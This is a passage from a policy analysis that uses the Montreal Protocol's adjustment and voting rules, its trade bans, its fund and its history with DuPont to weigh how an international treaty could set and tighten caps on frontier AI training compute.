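That panel would also need a narrow question. Finke considers an expert council that would judge whether AI development has become safe, and expects governments to disagree with it about which dangers count. One government might worry mostly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Experts can also disagree about how much less compute a developer now needs to match a particular 2026 model, but they can test their answers. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the general problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The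 UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want science that accounts for politics, while scientists need independence from politics to be credible. A narrow technical question makes this conflict easier to manage, though a government that dislikes a tighter cap will still have a reason to dispute the factor.

### Votes weighted by compute

Some governments would want votes to reflect each country's share of AI computing power, much as the ozone treaty originally required supporters to represent half of total consumption. The effect of such a rule depends on the shares, so the table shows who could block a proposal through the compute condition alone under two invented distributions. In the first, the United States has 70 per cent of the compute, China 15 and everyone else 15. In the second, the shares are 45, 30 and 25.

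| Supporters must hold | Shares of 70, 15 and 15 | Shares of 45, 30 and 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least half of compute | The US alone | No state alone; the US and China together, or either one with all the others |
| At least two-thirds | The US alone; China and all the others together could not | The US alone; China with a few others |
| At least 90 per cent | The US or China alone; the others if most of them unite | The US or China alone; the others if nearly half of them unite |

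Under the first distribution, the 1987 rule would give the United States a veto, while China could be outvoted on every proposal. China's 15 per cent could block a proposal only if the threshold were above 85 per cent. A threshold that high would come close to requiring consensus between the two countries, and would also give groups of smaller states a veto.

Changes in shares could also shift voting power without an amendment to the treaty. If the American share fell from 70 to 45 per cent, the United States would lose its sole veto under the rule of one half. Governments that foresaw this would have a reason to build more data centres. Under the old ozone rule, a large CFC consumer would have lost votes by complying. A state wouldn't lose votes by obeying a cap on each training run, because the cap wouldn't reduce its stock of chips. But the parties would have to decide whether chips that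 an American company owns in the Gulf count towards the host country's share or the American one.

One advantage of weighting votes by chips is that governments would gain votes by revealing their hardware, if only declared and inspected chips counted. This might be useful in a treaty that depends on finding every large cluster, though it would reward the countries with the most chips.

The ozone treaty's present double majority would not suit an AI treaty well unless the voting groups were changed. The United States has one vote among the industrial countries and China one among the developing countries, so the others could outvote both, while the European Union could block any proposal alone. An AI treaty would need to group countries by their role in AI, for example into "host states" with a large share of the world's AI compute and all other parties. If only the United States and China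 qualified as host states, a majority of that group would require both. Each would have a veto, as under consensus, but they would also need the support of other countries.

The two related drafts take opposite positions on this. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a council that initially consists of the United States and China makes decisions by consensus. Other countries can recommend amendments and, if invited, join discussions. The council can amend the treaty for all parties the same way, without ratification, which is a much broader power than Article 2(9) grants.

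*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If the council can't reach consensus on a change to the thresholds within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, even if the United States and China vote against the change. An amendment, by contrast, requires that every party accept it, or that the council recommend it and no party reject it within 90 days.

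The 24-hour limit is worth copying in some form. Article 2(9) sets no deadline for reaching consensus, and a treaty about a fast-moving technology needs one. For a conference of more than a hundred governments, though, a week would be more realistic than a day.

### Tightening, loosening and emergencies

Scher and colleagues argue that their draft resists short-term pressure to relax the limits because every member of the council must agree to a change. That rule does make the written cap hard to raise. But it also lets each member veto a tighter cap, and a fixed cap becomes looser in effect as AI research progresses. If progress is tenfold a year, a government that wants a cap ten times looser only has to block every proposal for a year. The draft's ban on research would slow that progress, but probably not stop it.

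An automatic formula reverses the default, so the cap falls unless the parties agree to stop it. A government that wants a looser limit has to win support for it and can't get it by delaying. The 1987 text of the Protocol used a similar device for its cut to 50 per cent.

There is a good reason to make tightening easier than loosening: if the cap is too high, a company may train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards doesn't remove it. The parties can raise a cap that proves too low, though they will have lost some time and benefits. Barnett notes that the largest models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. Other governments could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy. Running such a model also takes only a few chips, while training one may take 10,000 or more.

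The usual counterargument is that strict limits also do harm, such as delaying medical research. A more serious problem for the drafter is that a rule against loosening can discourage tightening. A government that isn't sure about a proposed limit might accept it for a year, but vote against it if a few opponents of loosening could later keep it in place forever. An end date makes it easier for such a government to vote yes, but Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the time to prepare for a burst of larger training runs.

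Finke recommends setting up a new organisation at the start of a fixed period and having it define, by the end, the conditions under which AI development can safely resume. These conditions would have to reflect the danger accurately and be easy to verify, but making them more accurate tends to make them harder to verify. For example, it is easy to verify that two years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer.

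Exceptions need as much care as the cap, and a narrow exception should always be easier to adopt than a general relaxation. Both MIRI-style drafts allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. In the version with 15 council members, an exception requires two-thirds of the council, while a change to the cap requires only a simple majority. Eight members who wanted to help a medical project but couldn't get the ten votes for an exception could instead raise the cap for everyone.

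For emergencies, both drafts let the head of the technical body change the training thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research at once, if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. Nothing like this exists in Article 2(9). It seems the most useful addition in either text, but it has gaps:

- The power covers any "changes", so an official could use it to loosen a limit, for example to let one country build an AI system for defence.
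- The drafts don't settle whether the official can issue a second 30-day order when the first expires.
- In the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can let an emergency limit lapse by withholding approval.

An emergency limit also has to apply to training that has already begun. Large runs can take months, and a limit on new runs alone would not cover the model that caused the alarm. The technical body in both drafts has a separate power to pause a particular run, or a class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. Such a pause would often work better than an emergency cap, because it affects only the developers concerned.

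### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines a slow automatic formula with votes to correct it. The formula stops after two years so that a government joining the treaty knows how far the cap can fall without a vote (from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³). If the United States and China were the only host states, either could block a vote to tighten or loosen the cap. Tightening would still be easier than loosening, mainly because the formula and the emergency power don't require their agreement. The 60-day emergency period leaves time for 30 days' notice and a week of negotiation before the parties vote whether to confirm the limit.

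| Text of the clause | Departure from Article 2(9) |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The parties may change the training cap, approval threshold, unmonitored-chip limit, required wait and efficiency factor. | AI quantities replace national limits and chemical factors. |
| 2. For two years, the cap and approval threshold fall monthly, at a rate of threefold a year. | Article 2(9) has no automatic changes. |
| 3. An independent panel with access to training records publishes the efficiency factor every three months. | Ozone assessments come at least every four years, without access to company records. |
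| 4. Proposals require 30 days' notice. After seven days without consensus, any party may call a vote. | Notice is six months, and the search for consensus has no time limit. |
| 5. Tightening requires a majority of parties voting and of host states, meaning those with over 5 per cent of declared AI compute. Loosening, including slowing paragraph 2, requires two-thirds of each. | The same majorities apply in both directions, and the groups are developing and other countries. |
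| 6. The Director may tighten any limit except the chip limit immediately, for 60 days. The parties may confirm it under paragraph 5. | Article 2(9) has no emergency power. |
| 7. Changes bind all parties on notification and cover training under way. New chip limits apply after 120 days. | Adjustments also bind all parties, but normally six months after notification. |

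## Whether states would accept and obey such a clause

A clause like this is useful only if governments join the treaty, let other parties tighten the limits that bind them, and then obey those limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have mostly done so, but under favourable conditions. DeSombre called the ozone case "remarkably particular" and thought these conditions made the treaty more likely to succeed than agreements on later environmental problems.

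Part of her argument is that the chemicals were few, mostly synthetic, and used by industry for a limited range of purposes. Scientists could also resolve the main uncertainties faster than in most environmental disputes. Politically, it helped that the rich industrial countries were both the most worried about the ozone layer and the most responsible for harming it, so they could begin by regulating their own companies.

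Like CFC production, frontier AI development is concentrated in a small number of companies, and most of the AI companies are in the United States and China. But the most capable models have far more uses than CFCs had, and no measurement has established how dangerous they are as clearly as flights into the ozone hole established that chlorine was destroying ozone. The US and Chinese governments could do the most to limit frontier AI, but they are also the most determined to lead in it.

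### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

According to a common account, governments gave up very little in the ozone treaty because substitutes for CFCs were ready in 1987. If so, the treaty would be a weak precedent for limits on AI, which has no ready substitute.

According to DeSombre, DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations for the Protocol were under way. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) explains that DuPont's scientists had already identified several possible compounds, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Most of the substitutes chemists knew of were not yet for sale in September 1986, when DuPont stated that it could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if the market or regulators gave it a reason to.

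In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) tested whether the treaty changed this. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each of the 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone, and chose the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. A general boom in chemical research should have raised the counts for both groups.

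Her second method treats the 14 substitutes as one group and compares them with a weighted mix of pollutants that matches their earlier history. She found large increases with both methods.

| Method | Extra patents, 1988 to 1992 | Extra articles, 1988 to 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each substitute separately | 21 a year per molecule, up about 400% | 13 a year per molecule, up more than 500% |
| All 14 as one group | 84 a year in total, up about 135% | 49 a year in total, up about 180% |

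The figures differ partly because about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one molecule, and the first method counts those patents several times. The lower figures are therefore safer, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua considered whether companies had made their inventions before the treaty and kept them secret. If so, patent filings should have jumped as soon as governments signed it, but they rose gradually. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase well either, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered.

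The study counts patents, not products that worked. It also can't fully separate the treaty's influence from that of other events that affected only CFCs, such as the discovery of the ozone hole. The estimate covers everything that followed the 1987 signing, including the changes of 1990 and 1992 and the American laws that implemented them.

The increase in patents was statistically significant by 1989, before the parties adopted their first adjustment in June 1990. The adjustments therefore can't have started this research, though companies may have begun it partly because they expected stricter limits. Dugoua describes a cycle in which a modest but binding cut makes companies innovate, the new technology makes further cuts cheaper, and governments then agree to deeper ones. A fast adjustment procedure suits that cycle if the first cut is binding.

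Taxes also helped. In 1990 the United States began taxing CFC-11 at $1.37 a pound, with rates for other chemicals scaled by their ozone-depleting potential. By 1995 the rate for CFC-11 was $5.35, and DeSombre reports that many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. Some writers give taxes more credit than they give the treaty's limits, but DeSombre doubts that the United States would have adopted its tax without the treaty.

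### What could replace a restricted AI system?

A less capable model would be enough for many customers. A company that uses AI to sort invoices could keep its present system, and a hospital could use one trained only to read scans. A treaty that clearly permitted such substitutes would meet less resistance.

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could provide those. An army or a research company may want an AI model because it is more capable than its rival's. A treaty limiting frontier AI would restrict that advantage, so nothing could substitute for it.

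Limits on CFCs rewarded companies for finding chemicals that did less damage to ozone. A cap on training compute would reward them for getting the same capability from less compute. This algorithmic progress would allow more capable models under a fixed cap, so the effect that Dugoua found would work against the treaty. Restrictions on research into training methods are meant to prevent this, but they would require governments to suppress the kind of innovation that the ozone treaty depended on.

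A limit on a specific danger would give companies a better incentive. For instance, if a treaty restricted only models that could help someone make a biological weapon, developers would have a reason to build capable models without that ability. But such a limit would have the same measurement problems as any other capability threshold.

### Why DuPont wanted regulation

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It argued against controls for years, then endorsed an international protocol in September 1986.

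Maxwell and Briscoe explain this mainly by profits. American restrictions on CFC spray cans had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and the two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skills to make them. But customers would not pay the higher price while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Without a treaty, it also expected strict American rules that would not bind its European competitors.

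Others suspected that patents were a further motive. A campaign paper called *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, as saying in 1990 that the patents on CFCs had expired and that the treaty let companies sell "new, more profitable compounds". DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision, and the commercial explanation does not depend on them.

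DuPont, the largest company that a tightening clause would affect, gave the clause unusual support. Glas writes in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that after the company decided in 1988 to leave the CFC business, it urged governments to ratify the Protocol quickly. It also urged them to immediately start the treaty's assessment process, which leads to adjustments, so that they could consider further steps.

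DuPont's support had limits. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign database. By 1991 its executives were encouraging the American government to move faster, and the ban for industrial countries took effect in January 1996, six months before the date in DuPont's warning. The company also argued against early limits on HCFCs, which it was selling as replacements.

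Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' choices of technology largely shaped how the parties tightened the treaty between 1988 and 1995. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they depended on chemical companies to say what was feasible. Thirteen producers shared the cost of testing the substitutes for safety while competing to sell them. In 1988 nobody expected commercial production of the refrigerant HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would begin production by the end of 1990.

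The companies that used CFCs mattered as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in March 1988 American appliance makers were "pinning [their] hopes on Du Pont" for a new refrigerant. Electronics firms changed how they cleaned circuit boards without waiting for DuPont, which lost some of its most profitable CFC sales as a result.

If Falkner is right, the clause deserves less credit for the speed of the phase-out, because the parties were often adopting dates that industry had just made possible. But the clause still let the parties adopt them within months.

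### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Some AI companies and many of their employees now want limits too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

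Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the main companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed US legislation that would let the government block risky training runs and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

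Critics doubt the industry's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

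The DuPont case suggests that a company's selfish motive for supporting a limit is not a good reason to reject the limit. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes made the ozone limits easier to adopt and meet. A company's motive matters less than whether it would still gain when the parties tightened the limit again.

AI companies are in a weaker position because they have no substitute product to sell, though a cap could still save them money on training and reduce competition. Suppose a treaty bans new training runs above a compute cap but allows the continued use of existing models, including some trained with more compute than the cap allows. Their owners would keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train models at the same scale. The owners might welcome this first cap but fight a later one that restricted their existing models. Governments could learn a lot by asking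 companies now whether they would accept limits on models already on sale.

Another difference is that the higher price of CFC substitutes was spread thinly over many buyers, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would have this advantage, because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits widely dispersed. A cap on frontier AI looks more like climate policy, because a few companies and their investors would bear much of the cost and could afford to lobby against it.

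### Counting tonnes and catching cheats

Few factories made CFCs, so counting the chemicals at the factories and at the border worked well enough for the treaty. But when industrial countries ended their own production, smugglers started bringing CFCs in. DeSombre reports that in some American ports smuggled CFCs were second only to illegal drugs in value, and that by industry estimates up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market.

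Different deadlines made the smuggling possible, because developing countries could still produce CFCs legally and Russia had extra time to stop. Customs officers had trouble telling new gas from recycled gas, which was legal. Drivers created much of the demand, because converting a car's air conditioner to a new refrigerant cost $200 to $800 and taxes had made the legal gas expensive. DeSombre expected the problem to shrink as people scrapped their old cars. The parties added a licensing system in 1997.

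A compute cap that is the same in every country would avoid the problem of different deadlines. But smuggling could do more lasting damage, because a smuggled chip can run for years, while a canister of CFCs is soon empty.

The best-known violation of the ozone treaty involved CFC-11, which all countries had to stop making by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that its emissions had unexpectedly increased. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that China then took some targeted action, though the group wanted more oversight worldwide.

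The CFC-11 case was solved because air measurements showed that someone was releasing the gas, whatever governments had reported, and investigators then found the source. The HFC-23 gap remains unresolved because scientists have the air measurements but not enough evidence of where the gas comes from. Even for CFC-11, the scientists' report came eight years after the ban.

AI has no equivalent of the atmospheric evidence. Satellites can spot a large data centre and estimate how much power it uses, but it may look much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could estimate the total from the hardware:

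operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds spent training

Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but only the operator knows how long the chips spent on training, unless it gives inspectors its records or the hardware keeps a log. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations in only about 28 hours.

This is a serious weakness by the standard of *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), a paper about cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere. The paper draws on the Montreal Protocol and nuclear inspections to argue that states cooperate more easily when each can measure the same quantity with its own instruments. Three of its four authors work at Stardust Labs, which has an interest in making such a scheme look governable, but the general point is sound. The paper also proposes marking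 the particles during manufacture so that a sample shows who made them. Governments could similarly track the location of AI chips by serial number, but that would not show what the chips are computing.

Employees may be the best independent source of evidence. Training a frontier model involves many people, and the July letter suggests that a good number of them want limits. A treaty could protect and reward those who report violations. This would help less in a country where speaking up is dangerous.

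Parties to the ozone treaty can also be patient with countries that break its rules, because a few extra tonnes of CFCs do only a little extra damage. The Implementation Committee publishes its concerns and helps these countries comply, and countries can report their own failures and ask for more time. An AI treaty would need to stop violations early, with much more intrusive inspections, because a single illegal training run might produce a model that nobody can withdraw.

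### Trade bans and payments

Under Article 4 of the Protocol, parties may not trade controlled substances with states outside the treaty. The ban also covers products containing these substances, and negotiators threatened to add goods made using them. A country without CFC factories would lose its supply if it stayed out, and a country with factories would lose most of its customers. Companies could not escape the limits by moving production abroad and exporting from there. Dugoua thinks the trade restrictions helped persuade companies that the treaty was binding, and notes that other economists credit the restrictions with bringing nearly every country into the treaty.

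DeSombre is less convinced, because China and India could make their own CFCs and might have formed a trading bloc with other countries outside the treaty. When the parties negotiated the London changes, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined. In one forecast, China and India together would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008, so the treaty could not succeed without them.

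In her account, the Multilateral Fund was decisive. China joined the treaty soon after the parties agreed on the fund, and India followed in 1992. Much of the fund's money goes to suppliers of equipment, chemicals and expertise in industrial countries, which gave companies there a reason to support it. A committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries decides which projects to pay for.

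These explanations fit together fairly well. Trade bans pressured countries that depended on imports, while payments persuaded countries that could supply themselves. The dates don't prove that the fund alone brought in China and India, because at the London meeting the parties also gave developing countries more voting power.

Donors had contributed about US$5 billion by November 2023. The Ozone Secretariat reported that only $360 million of the $695 million for 2027 to 2029 is new money, or $120 million a year from all donors combined.

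Paying countries to comply also meant that developing countries could increase production before their limits began and expect the fund to pay for closing the factories later. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee refused such requests and stopped paying to convert any plant built after August 1995. If an AI fund paid countries to give up data centres, it would need a similar cut-off date, preferably before negotiations began.

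The closest AI counterpart to the trade ban would be refusing to sell advanced chips, chip-making equipment or cloud computing to countries outside the treaty. Members could also stop outsiders from selling AI services to their citizens. Banning goods made with the help of an illegal model would hardly work, because a customs officer can't tell which model was used to design a drug or write a program.

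Access to AI could replace most of the money. Most developing countries rely on the United States or China for AI technology, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. Many of these countries care more about getting chips and data centres than about writing their own rules. A treaty that offered its members permitted models and the computers to run them would appeal to such countries.

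Neither incentive would work on the United States or China. Both have their own AI companies, like the countries that could make their own CFCs in 1987, and a fund the size of the ozone treaty's would not tempt them. Wilkinson and colleagues put China's AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The ozone fund's three-year budget is less than 1 per cent of either. If only one of the two joined, the other could supply every country that stayed out, but if both did, most other countries would have little choice but to join.

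The Stimson Center recommends the same mixture of rewards and penalties for cyberspace. The comparison is useful because governments may want to hide both AI and cyberattacks. But rewards and penalties work only when others can tell who broke the rules, and the ozone treaty had an unusually good way of detecting violations.

### Would the United States or China accept being outvoted?

CFCs were a product worth about a billion dollars a year, and no government relied on them for its military power. A country that gave them up a little too early lost some money. The United States and China each see AI as a way to gain or keep a global lead, and each fears what would happen if the other gained that lead first.

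Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that this rivalry makes binding AI agreements nearly impossible for now. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Their paper appeared in March 2026, before the companies called for a slowdown.

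The American position has shifted only slightly since then. In early November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", and TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seems willing to slow down.

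In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though it said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

None of these statements addresses a voting clause. Still, a government that opposes robust regulation is unlikely to let a conference of other states impose it, and one that controls exports of AI technology is unlikely to open its training records to foreign inspectors. Probably neither country would join a treaty today that let other states tighten its limits over its objection.

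No party to the ozone treaty has ever been outvoted, so the treaty doesn't show that great powers accept being bound by a vote they lost. China agreed to the faster HCFC phase-out in 2007 only after it won concessions on funding and the baseline. When the large CFC consumers accepted the adjustment clause in 1987, the voting rule let them jointly block any proposal. They gave up that protection three years later, after the main companies had decided to leave the CFC business. This history supports starting an AI treaty with a veto for the leading states more than starting without one.

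Governments' positions can change quickly after a shock. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the ozone hole broke the political deadlock while scientists were still arguing about its cause, because the public found a hole in the sky more frightening than a gradual decline. Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI crisis could have a similar effect. They draw their examples from disasters such as Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new international rules, rather than from the ozone treaty. They recommend that governments prepare treaty texts in advance, and these could include an adjustment clause. Drafters would have to avoid writing the clause only for the last crisis.

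### What a narrow scope or a veto would cost

The clause would be more acceptable if the treaty settled in advance how far a vote can go. For example, it could let the parties lower the training cap from 10²⁴ operations to 10²², but no further, and forbid them to regulate anything else by vote. The United States and China would then know the strictest limit a vote could impose on them. Governments accepted the ozone clause partly because they knew where the limits were heading.

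The drawback is that once the parties reach the lower bound, any further cut needs an amendment. If they lower the cap just fast enough to offset algorithmic progress, a hundredfold range lasts two years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year. It lasts a little over four years if progress is threefold a year and between six and seven if it is twofold. The parties would need an amendment sooner if the danger moved outside the agreed scope.

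The other solution is a veto, for named states or through votes weighted by compute. It would give the United States and China the strongest protection, but a state that wants to stay ahead could block every cut. The table shows how much looser a fixed cap would become during different delays. The first row uses the notice and negotiation periods in the illustrative clause above, and the last two use delays from the history of the ozone treaty.

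| Route to a tighter cap | Time | If compute needed halves each year | If it falls tenfold each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vote that nobody blocks | 37 days | 1.07 times looser | 1.3 times looser |
| A veto that delays agreement for a year | 12 months | 2 times | 10 times |
| An amendment, from adoption to entry into force, at Copenhagen's pace | 19 months | 3 times | 38 times |
| A wait as long as the one for the HCFC agreement of 2007 | 6 years | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

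The last figure is only illustrative, because progress is unlikely to continue at a constant rate for six years under a cap. But it shows that the parties to an AI treaty could not wait for a reluctant government as long as the ozone parties did.

A veto does less harm than it appears from the table if the state that holds it would otherwise stay out of the agreement or ignore the vote. A cut that binds every country except the United States or China would leave much of the world's frontier AI unrestricted. The veto does real harm when a government would have complied reluctantly without it, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether a government would comply.

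The automatic threefold yearly cut in the illustrative clause would reduce the damage from a deadlock. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a year of deadlock would leave the cap about 3.3 times too loose instead of 10 times. The United States and China would have to accept that schedule when they join, but they would know exactly what they were accepting and would not have to trust a majority of other states.
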